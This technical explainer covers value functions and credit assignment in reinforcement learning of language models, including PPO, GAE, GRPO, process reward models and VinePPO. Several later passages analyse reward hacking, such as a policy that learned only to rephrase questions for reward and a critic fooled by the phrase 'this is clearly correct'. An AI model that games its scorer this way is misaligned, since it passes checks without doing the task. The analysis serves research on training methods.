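# Value functions in reinforcement learning of language models: critics, PPO, GRPO and credit over long tasks

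## Sutskever's claim and what a value function is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. AI companies use it to teach language models to reason through mathematics, write software and operate tools. A long attempt at such a task usually gets only one score, at the end, so the training method has to determine which of the thousands of earlier steps contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One tool for addressing it is a value function, which predicts the final score from an unfinished attempt.

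On 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he first described the usual training method. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of actions or "thoughts", and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every action. If the task takes a long time, the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution. Sutskever called this the naive method and said that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, were "ostensibly" trained this way.

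A value function would provide a training signal before a task ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows before the game is over that the last move was bad, and that the moves leading up to it probably were too. Sutskever applied this idea to mathematics and programming. If a model explores an approach and concludes after a thousand steps that it is unpromising, a training signal could already go back to the point where the model chose that approach, long before there is a solution to grade.

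Patel doubted this. Citing *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Patel said that the space of possible attempts may be too wide for anyone to learn which intermediate points lead to success, and that a model writing code will often have a wrong idea, go back and change it. Sutskever replied that this "sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning". He said the prediction might be difficult, but not beyond deep learning. He expected developers to start using value functions, if they weren't already. Sutskever has a good record in the field, but he offered no experiment to support this forecast.

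Sutskever claimed only that value functions would make training more efficient. He said that long rollouts (complete attempts at a task) use a lot of computing power and each yields relatively little learning, so people who got good at value functions would use the same resources more productively. But he also said that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, "just more slowly". He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalize far worse than people do, and he did not say that a value function would fix that.

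Sutskever also compared value functions to emotions. He recalled reading about a patient who lost all feeling after brain damage. The patient remained articulate but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions, as if a built-in value function were missing. On this view, a learner driver has such a function and can immediately sense how badly the drive is going without being told by a teacher. The case is weak evidence for the analogy because the damage may have impaired the patient's thinking as well as the emotions, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* points out.

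### Text generation as states and actions

Sutskever's claim is easier to understand if we treat writing as a series of decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, uses the standard definitions. The state s is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has written so far. The action a is the next token. The policy, π(a | s), is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout runs from the prompt to the final answer, and the outcome reward R is the single score at its end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

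The horizon, meaning the number of tokens or actions between the start and the reward, varies widely. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, which act over many turns and use tools, can have even longer horizons. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and fails the task, a single end-of-task score penalizes that call and dozens of good later ones by the same amount.

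The value of a state, V(s), is the expected outcome reward if the current policy carries on from s. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is just the probability of success. Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the policy has taken a particular action a, and the advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy would on average from that state. When a model is only writing text, adding token a to state s produces exactly one next state, with no reward in between. So Q(s, a) equals the value of that next state, and the token's advantage is the change in value it causes. This does not hold for agents from one turn to the next, because something the policy does not control, such as a web page or a program's output, comes in between.

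V(s) averages over everything the policy might still do, including backtracking. A wrong idea lowers the value only slightly if the policy nearly always corrects it. The value function therefore remains well defined despite the backtracking that Patel raised, but backtracking makes it harder to estimate, because a good estimate has to account for both the quality of the text so far and the policy's ability to repair it.

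Here is a small example. A policy facing a mathematics problem picks method A or method B with equal chance and then works the method through. Method A succeeds 80% of the time and method B 20%. Before the choice,

V(start) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

After the policy chooses B, the value is V(after B) = 0.2. Choosing B therefore has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and choosing A has an advantage of +0.3. These numbers are the same whether or not a particular attempt with method B succeeds.

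### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training has to turn such numbers into changes in the model's parameters, θ. Policy gradient methods do so by estimating the direction in which a small change to θ raises the expected reward J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of a rollout, and E is the average over many rollouts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, Lambert describes the formula as a product of two parts. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes token aₜ more likely, and the weight Ψₜ measures how good that token was. Training makes the token more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

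In the procedure that Sutskever described, Ψₜ is the outcome reward R, the same for every token. This gives the right direction on average, but a very noisy estimate of it from any one rollout. The standard remedy is a baseline: a number b(s), which may depend on the state but not on the action, that the method subtracts from the reward. The subtraction leaves the average direction alone, as Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, show in a short proof. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, the baseline's average contribution at any state is

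Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s)

= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

The choice of weight can greatly affect the noise in the updates. Suppose that the policy in the example has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing method A over method B. The average update is 0.15 in favour of A, whichever weight the method uses. With the raw reward as the weight, the variance of the update between rollouts is about 0.10. Subtracting V(start) = 0.5 reduces it to 0.04. With the exact advantage as the weight, the variance is zero because every rollout moves the parameter by exactly 0.15 in favour of A, even when B was chosen and happened to succeed. Real problems are more complicated, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control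 Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, say that weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true advantage is unknown, so the training method has to estimate it.

This arithmetic fits the remark that a value function only saves time. If the average direction is the same with or without the baseline, then enough rollouts will average the noise away. But Schulman and colleagues point out that the noise gets worse as the horizon grows, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. On a task of a hundred thousand tokens, training without a value function could well be too slow to be worth doing.

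### Bootstrapping

In practice the value function is a trained network called the critic, which for language models is usually itself a large language model. PPO, long the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning of language models, trains a critic alongside the policy, while GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, doesn't use one.

A critic that serves only as a baseline still leaves the method waiting for the grade, since it needs a reward to subtract from. Bootstrapping removes the wait by putting the critic's prediction at a later point in place of the reward that has not yet arrived. Write V̂ for the critic's estimate of V. After k further tokens of a rollout that has not finished, the estimated advantage of token t is

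V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

and no grade appears in it anywhere. Sutskever's scenario corresponds to k = 1,000: take the estimate once the line of attack has visibly failed, subtract the estimate from before the model chose it, and assign the fall to the choice. With k = 1 the same fall would go to the token at which the failure became plain, unless the critic had already marked the branch down when the model entered it.

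Sutton and Barto illustrate the idea with a drive home from work. You leave the office expecting the drive to take 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes you are stuck in traffic and expect to need another 25. A method that learns only from final outcomes can't correct the first estimate until you get home. A bootstrapping method, which the textbook describes as learning "a guess from a guess", starts moving that estimate from 30 towards 50 while you are still in traffic.

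There is some evidence that bootstrapping speeds up learning. In Sutton and Barto's test on a five-state random walk, bootstrapped predictions were consistently closer to the true values than predictions trained only on final outcomes. They report that bootstrapping usually learns faster in practice on tasks with an element of chance, though they knew of no general proof. A five-state walk visits the same states repeatedly, but a language model hardly ever writes the same thousand tokens twice, so its critic has to generalize from one text to another.

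Bootstrapping can introduce bias. Suppose the critic's estimate of V(after A) is correct at 0.8, but its estimate of V(after B) is wrong at 0.9. The bootstrapped advantage of choosing B is then 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, against +0.3 for choosing A, so on average training makes B, the worse method, more likely. More rollouts do not help as long as the critic stays wrong, because every rollout that chooses B repeats the error. A mistake of the same size in a baseline would only have added noise. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than noise because noise only means that more samples are needed, while bias can keep an algorithm from converging or lead it to a poor solution however many samples it gets. The case for bootstrapping therefore depends on how accurate the critic is, which is what Patel and Sutskever disagreed about.

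### Finer credit and earlier signal

Sutskever's thousand-step scenario combines two benefits that can occur separately. The first is more precise credit within a finished rollout. Suppose the policy chooses method B, which usually fails, but still gets the right answer. The reward minus the baseline is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and without a critic every token receives that weight, including the tokens that chose B. An accurate critic divides the +0.5 between the steps. The choice of B gets −0.3 because it lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.2, and the tokens that follow share +0.8 as the value rises from 0.2 to 1. Training then discourages the choice of B and encourages the later steps that led to the right answer. The policy learns more from each rollout, but it still has to write the whole attempt, and a grader still has to score it.

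The other benefit is that the critic gives a usable signal before the rollout has finished. As soon as the policy commits to method B, the critic's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the training algorithm could use that change of −0.3 immediately. It could even abandon the attempt without generating the remaining tokens. Updating parameters before the end of a trajectory is an old idea. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes methods with a policy and a critic that do this.

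The critic must be much more accurate if training uses its signal before a rollout ends. In a finished rollout, the real grade anchors the total, and a critic that misjudges the middle will misplace some of the credit. In an unfinished rollout, the critic's estimate is the only evidence, and any bias in it goes straight into the policy. Training still needs final grades, because the critic can only have learned that method B tends to fail from earlier attempts that ran to the end. A training method can also assign credit more finely without shortening any rollouts, so an experiment in which a critic improves learning from completed attempts does not show that training can stop waiting for attempts to finish.

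## How PPO and GRPO assign credit

After an attempt ends, PPO and GRPO both turn its score into a weight for each token. PPO uses a critic to set the weights, so they can differ from one token to the next. GRPO compares the attempt with other attempts at the same prompt and gives all of its tokens the same weight. On average, the two methods still push the policy in nearly the same direction, and they differ mainly in how noisy each update is.

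### PPO with human feedback

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to follow instructions from people's rankings of its answers. The set-up in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) became the template for this kind of training. It involves four models:

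- The policy is the language model that OpenAI wanted to improve. It came in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and it had already learned from answers that people wrote.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.
- The reward model reads a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single number, which predicts how much people would like the answer. It had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings of four to nine answers per prompt.
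- The critic estimates the value at every token of an unfinished answer. It also had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model.

In each update, the policy first generates a batch of 512 answers. The reward model scores each complete answer, and that score becomes the reward for the last token. A small penalty, 0.02 × log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)), is also subtracted from every token's reward, where π_ref is the reference model. On average this penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the reference model, which discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The critic then estimates the value at each token, and the algorithm computes an advantage Âₜ from those estimates and the rewards.

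Next the policy takes several steps on the batch. OpenAI split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each one, so from the second part onwards the policy was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. PPO allows for this with the ratio ρₜ between a token's current probability and its probability when the old policy wrote it. For each token, the algorithm maximizes

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

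where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε was 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 12%, raising it further no longer improves the objective. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 8%. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum leaves the full incentive to correct it in place.

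In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The advantage estimate Âₜ determines how credit is divided, and clipping only limits how far the policy then moves.

PPO trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate at each token and a target computed from the same rollouts. In the simplest case, the target is the reward the answer eventually received.

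OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter critic even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. Larger reward models might predict rankings better, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and they would have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

### Generalized advantage estimation

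PPO usually computes its advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues described in their 2015 paper. GAE starts from the change in the critic's estimate at each token, plus any reward that arrives there:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

If we ignore the penalty, rₜ is zero until the last token, where it equals the outcome reward R. The value after the last token is zero, since there is nothing left to earn. GAE then adds up these changes from token t onwards, counting later ones less:

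Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The general formula also contains a discount factor, γ, which shrinks later rewards. OpenAI applied no discount to InstructGPT.

With λ = 0, only δₜ remains. This is full bootstrapping: a token gets credit for the change in the critic's estimate that it caused, and for nothing that happened later. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave

Âₜ = R − V̂(sₜ)

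so the critic serves only as a baseline. This estimate introduces no bias however bad the critic is, but it contains all the luck of the rest of the rollout.

Values of λ between 0 and 1 are a compromise. With λ = 0.95, a change in value 20 tokens later gets 36% of its full weight, and one 100 tokens later gets less than 1%. Setting λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas discounting introduces bias even if the critic is perfect.

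### GRPO

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which has no critic. For each question the policy writes a group of G outputs, and a grader gives them rewards R₁ to R_G. The advantage of output i is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Every token in output i gets this same advantage, and the policy then takes a clipped step as in PPO. GRPO keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but applies it separately so that it doesn't complicate the advantages.

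If four outputs in a group of eight are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only two are correct, those two get about +1.73 each and the six wrong ones about −0.58.

DeepSeekMath gives two reasons for dropping the critic. First, a critic is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computing power. Second, usually only the last token receives a score, which may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The extra memory and computation are a real burden, although InstructGPT shows that a critic can be much smaller than its policy. The concern about accuracy is similar to the doubt that Patel raised with Sutskever.

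GRPO still estimates the value function, but only at one state per prompt. It samples several attempts at the prompt, and their mean reward is an estimate of V(start), the policy's chance of success before it has written anything. It has no estimate for any later state. The sampling also takes compute. DeepSeekMath generated 64 outputs for every question.

DeepSeekMath reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that GRPO is better than PPO.

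DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, whose success helped make reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers a standard way to train reasoning models (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*). GRPO became popular because of its efficiency and R1's success, according to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), and researchers have since developed many variants.

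### Groups that teach nothing, and the division

When every output in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This is common on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no correct output, and so will about 53% of groups of 64. DAPO, a GRPO variant, filters out groups with identical rewards. A good critic could still provide a signal on these groups, because some failed attempts lose their chance of success at an identifiable step.

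Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages when nearly all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, because the standard deviation is then small. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a difficulty bias, since it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight for large groups as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy solves the prompt. The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

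The original formula also divides each output's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong answer, which encourages the policy to make its wrong answers longer.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both divisions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept making responses longer even after rewards had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. Five popular open-source versions of PPO also divided by response length, so the problem was not specific to GRPO.

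### Credit for a lucky rollout

In the two-method example, PPO and GRPO can treat the same attempt very differently. Suppose the policy picks method B, which succeeds only 20% of the time, and happens to get the right answer. If we simplify by treating the work after that choice as a single step and assuming the critic is exact, the critic's estimate is 0.5 before the choice and 0.2 after it.

| Method | Credit for choosing B in the lucky rollout | Credit for the rest of that rollout | Average credit for choosing B |
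|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| GRPO, half the group correct | +1 | +1 | −0.6 |

With λ = 0, PPO gives each step its exact advantage, so it discourages the choice of B even though the answer was right. With λ = 1, the choice of B gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, because the estimate includes the good luck that followed. GRPO gives every step an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. So on this rollout, both GRPO and PPO with λ = 1 encourage the worse method.

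But only one in five of the rollouts that choose B succeeds. The other four fail, and GRPO gives each of them −1. Its average credit for choosing B is therefore

0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

which is the true advantage of −0.3 divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. On average GRPO discourages B, as it should.

The steps after the choice also get the right update on average. Their exact advantages are +0.8 in a success and −0.2 in a failure, or +1.6 and −0.4 after dividing by 0.5. GRPO gives +1 and −1, which is 0.6 too low in both cases. Because this error is the same whatever the policy does next, it acts as a baseline and cancels out of the average update.

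### The same direction on average

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, proved that this holds in general. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, and with large groups,

average GRPO update ≈ ∇J / √(p(1 − p))

where ∇J is the update that a method with an exact critic would make on average. The proof starts from the reward minus V(start), which equals the sum of all the changes in value during the rollout. For any given token, the changes before it are already fixed when the policy picks the token, so they act as a baseline and cancel. The changes after it average to zero, because the value function already takes account of everything that might follow. That leaves the change caused by the token itself, which is its advantage.

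With rewards of 0 and 1, the average update has the right direction even in small groups. In any group with mixed results, the positive weights on the successes and the negative weights on the failures have the same total size. The average update therefore makes the policy's typical successes more likely and its typical failures less likely, which is the direction of ∇J. The number of successes affects only the size of the step. The group's mean includes the output's own reward, so strictly it isn't a valid baseline, but Murphy shows that for Dr. GRPO this only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor, which is 7/8 in a group of eight.

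This helps to interpret the bias that Yang and colleagues found in small groups. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. A group of eight with mixed results has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so before any division a correct answer gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.9. Yang and colleagues also showed that the bias disappears when the average includes groups with identical rewards. These groups contribute no update, so leaving them out can't change the direction in which a prompt moves the policy. The strength of each prompt's effect can still matter, and their reweighting scheme improved results on five mathematical benchmarks.

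Pang and Wang's proof of equivalence doesn't fully apply to GRPO as DeepSeekMath defined it, because the proof leaves out clipping, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the division by answer length. Dividing by length can change the direction of the average update because it weights long and short answers differently.

Uniform credit is therefore correct on average but noisy, which makes precise Sutskever's remark that training without a value function happens "just more slowly". In the two-method example, one GRPO rollout in five pushes the policy towards B. Estimating the average change in the policy's preference between A and B with a standard error of 10% would take about 180 rollouts. With an exact critic and λ = 0, one rollout would be enough.

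The gap can be much larger on long tasks. Suppose one step among thousands raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is fifty times the effect of the step. Averaging over about 2,500 rollouts containing that step would only reduce the noise to the size of the effect. A real critic would do worse than an exact one, and with λ below 1 its errors would add bias.

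### Is uniform credit a structural failure?

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu are harsher in their June 2026 workshop paper, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They call uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure", because when a rollout succeeds thanks to one good step, its filler is reinforced as much as that step. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and compared the gradients of the rollouts within each group. Whether the groups had two, four or eight rollouts, the gradients lay mostly along about two independent directions. They conclude that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain of reasoning matters.

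For a single answer with one score at the end, this doesn't contradict Pang and Wang's proof, which concerns the average over many updates. Mishra and colleagues describe the credit within one update, and they also call GRPO "exact for single-turn generation". The finding about two directions is harder to interpret because the experiment had no comparison run with a critic and larger groups still learned faster.

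The two papers differ on tasks with several turns. When an agent earns rewards along the way, GRPO's weight for a later turn includes rewards already received, and it subtracts V(start) when it should subtract the value of the current state. Mishra and colleagues say that this introduces a bias that grows with each turn. But both errors depend only on what happened before the agent acts, so they cancel out of the average update under the baseline rule derived earlier in their paper. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) work through this cancellation for past rewards in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The credit for an individual turn can still be badly off, which could add a great deal of noise over a long task. Mishra and colleagues may therefore well be right that GRPO is a poor way to learn which step mattered, but the reason would be slow learning rather than bias.

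## Scoring the intermediate steps of a solution

GRPO spreads one score evenly over an attempt, and PPO depends on a critic to divide it up. Another way to assign credit is to score each step directly with a process reward model. An outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. In its original form, a process reward model judges whether a step is correct, while a value function estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed from that point. Mistakes usually make success less likely, so the two often, but not always, agree.

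If a model correctly expands an algebraic expression that has nothing to do with the answer, a process reward model should give the step full marks. But the value stays the same, or falls if the policy tends to waste the rest of the attempt on the expression, so the step's advantage is zero or negative.

Suppose the policy has an 80% chance of success and makes an arithmetic error of a kind it corrects 95% of the time. A process reward model should mark the step as wrong, but the value falls only from 0.80 to about 0.76. This difference between a step's correctness and its effect on the value matters more for reasoning models, because they learn to recheck their work. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a point in training when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered earlier steps.

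### Human labels and sampled labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested the correctness approach. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, and people labeled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant correct and reasonable but making no progress. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In an early phase, when labelers built up solutions one step at a time, they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. The final scoring rule still counted neutral steps as correct. Labeling stopped at the first mistake, so the data don't show whether the model would have recovered from it.

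The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. For each of 500 test problems, it selected one of 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of the selected solutions had the right answer. It clearly beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, although the outcome model was trained on different solutions. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, the models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues didn't use the scores to train the policy, so their results show that step labels help to select good solutions, but not that they help reinforcement learning.

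*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labelers with sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model generated eight continuations from each step. The share that reach the right answer estimates the value function of that model, not of the policy being trained.

In practice, the researchers used a cruder label that fit more easily into their training software. It marks a step as good if any of the eight continuations succeeds. In the two-method example, this would mark method A as good almost every time and method B, which succeeds only 20% of the time, as good 83% of the time, removing much of the difference in value between them. In their tests, however, the choice of label did not substantially affect how well the scorer selected solutions.

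Wang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards in PPO, with one reward at the end of each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 31.3% on MATH and 81.8% on GSM8K, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and scoring the steps added about two points.

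### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a process reward should measure the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. They also argued that the chance should be that of a separate policy, which they called the prover. In their method, the weight on a step a taken from state s is

Q(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where Q belongs to the policy in training, A_μ is the step's advantage under the prover μ, and α sets how much the prover counts.

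The method uses a separate prover because of the baseline rule. If the prover were the policy itself, the weight would equal (1 + α) Q(s, a) − α V(s). The last term is a baseline, so the average update would point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone.

A good prover's success rate has to depend on which step the policy took. A very strong prover almost always succeeds whatever the step, and a very weak one almost always fails, so both give advantages close to zero. One option is a prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best. Suppose a hard problem has two approaches, with success rates of 8% and 2% per attempt. With four attempts these become about 28% and 8%, so the gap grows from 6 percentage points to about 21.

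The researchers trained a network to predict the prover's advantages and used it in reinforcement learning on Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient. The efficiency comparison counts training iterations and leaves out the extra rollouts needed to train the network. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it at solving problems.

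Setlur and colleagues tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success after that step, rather than with the change in that chance. The policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a useless restatement, so every restatement earned a high reward. Rewarding the change would have given each restatement a reward of about zero.

### Sampling values with VinePPO

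Values for intermediate steps can also be estimated without a trained scorer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this during training by returning to each step of a rollout, sampling nine new continuations from the current policy, and averaging their rewards. The advantage of a step is the change in this average from before the step to after it. The estimates are noisy, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, but they are unbiased because the continuations come from the current policy.

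The researchers also tested PPO's critic by comparing its estimates with a nearly exact value for each step, computed from 256 continuations. By the end of training, about 65% of the estimates were within 0.05 of that value. But when the critic was used to pick the best of five possible next steps, its accuracy was close to chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps were less similar to its training data.

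This critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, so it was well trained by a standard measure. But a critic can do well on that measure by recognizing which problems are easy and which attempts have already failed. Ranking alternative steps is harder because most steps barely change the chance of success. A critic can therefore be useful as a baseline but poor at identifying which step mattered.

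VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy about 3 times faster with the smaller model and 1.5 times faster with the larger one. It also avoids the 112 gigabytes of memory that a critic for the larger model needs. The comparison changes how the values are used as well as how accurate they are. PPO ran with λ = 1, which used the critic only as a baseline, while VinePPO credited each step with its own change in value.

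These experiments capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and the number of extra tokens needed grows quickly with length. Suppose each step has 100 tokens and continuations run as long as the rest of the original solution. A 1,000-token solution then needs about 45,000 extra tokens. A 30,000-token solution needs about 40 million, because there are 30 times as many starting points and each continuation is 30 times as long. Sampling from fewer points would use fewer tokens but make credit assignment coarser.

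### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons. Intermediate steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. DeepSeek also reported that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the policy finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the scorer to keep up would take computing power and complicate the process.

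The difficulty of defining steps matters less for value estimates, because a value function is defined after every token and step boundaries are a matter of convenience. Kazemnejad and colleagues split solutions mostly at line breaks and punctuation.

Sampling continuations also avoids the need to judge each step, at least when a program can check the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a model to judge whether whole solutions are correct and rewards only the final verdict. The model is more likely to reach the right verdict when it checks the steps accurately, so training improves its step checking without any step labels.

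Reward hacking is the most serious objection, and it applies to learned scorers of final answers too. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects learned scorers of both steps and final answers for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests such as writing, but limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because longer use could lead to hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that policies trained directly on process reward scores can exploit flaws in the scorer. Results in *Math-Shepherd* suggest that scorers also go out of date. Before reinforcement learning, using the scorer to choose among the policy's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting, but afterwards it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3%.

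One response is to replace the learned scorer with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) breaks a task into operations with declared input and output types and checks each operation against its declaration. Persuasive wording can't get a policy's output past such a check. But the method only works when the steps are typed operations, and an operation can pass the check without helping to solve the task.

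### Can the policy hack a critic?

Critics arguably avoid this problem because a critic's estimate is a baseline, which leaves the objective unchanged, whereas a process reward adds something new for the policy to maximize.

The argument is right when λ = 1. Each token's weight is then R − V̂(sₜ), and the critic makes its estimate before the policy picks the token. Suppose the critic wrongly raises its estimate whenever a solution contains the phrase "this is clearly correct". The policy gains nothing by writing the phrase, because R stays the same. Later tokens get lower weights, but this only adds noise. If a process reward model made the same mistake, the policy could get more reward by repeating the phrase. A critic doesn't protect against a faulty final grader, because R is wrong in that case.

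With λ below 1, the protection weakens. Suppose the phrase raises the critic's estimate by e, and the estimate falls back k tokens later. GAE counts the rise in full and the fall at a discount, so the phrase gets an undeserved advantage of

e − λᵏ e = (1 − λᵏ) e

The phrase keeps none of e when λ = 1. With λ = 0.95, it keeps 64% of e if the correction comes 20 tokens later and more than 99% if it comes 100 tokens later. With λ = 0, it keeps all of e, and the critic is in effect a process reward model that rewards changes in its own score.

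The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues work similarly. If each step also received credit for all later changes in the prover's chance of success, the total would be R minus the prover's chance before the step, so that chance would serve only as another baseline. Their formula credits a step only with its own change, which lets the prover influence the direction of training but also lets the prover's errors affect it.

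Unlike a fixed scorer, PPO's critic keeps training on the rewards that rollouts earn, so its estimate after the phrase should fall once the phrase has failed often enough. Whether this happens before the policy learns the trick depends on how quickly each learns. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best for PPO. This is consistent with harm from bootstrapping, but ordinary errors in the critic could explain it without any hacking. The fixed scorers in *Rewarding Progress* kept improving results throughout training, so the theoretical possibility of hacking does not always ruin a run. VinePPO's sampled values avoid the problem because the policy can raise them only by succeeding more often.

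### Credit for an agent's turns

An agent's work divides naturally into steps, since each turn usually ends in an action such as a search or a click. But it is often unclear whether an action was correct, so process reward models for agents estimate its quality from eventual outcomes, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Sampling continuations is also harder than in mathematics because, as Zhang points out, feeding the earlier text back into a model doesn't restore the outside environment, such as a website or files that the agent has changed.

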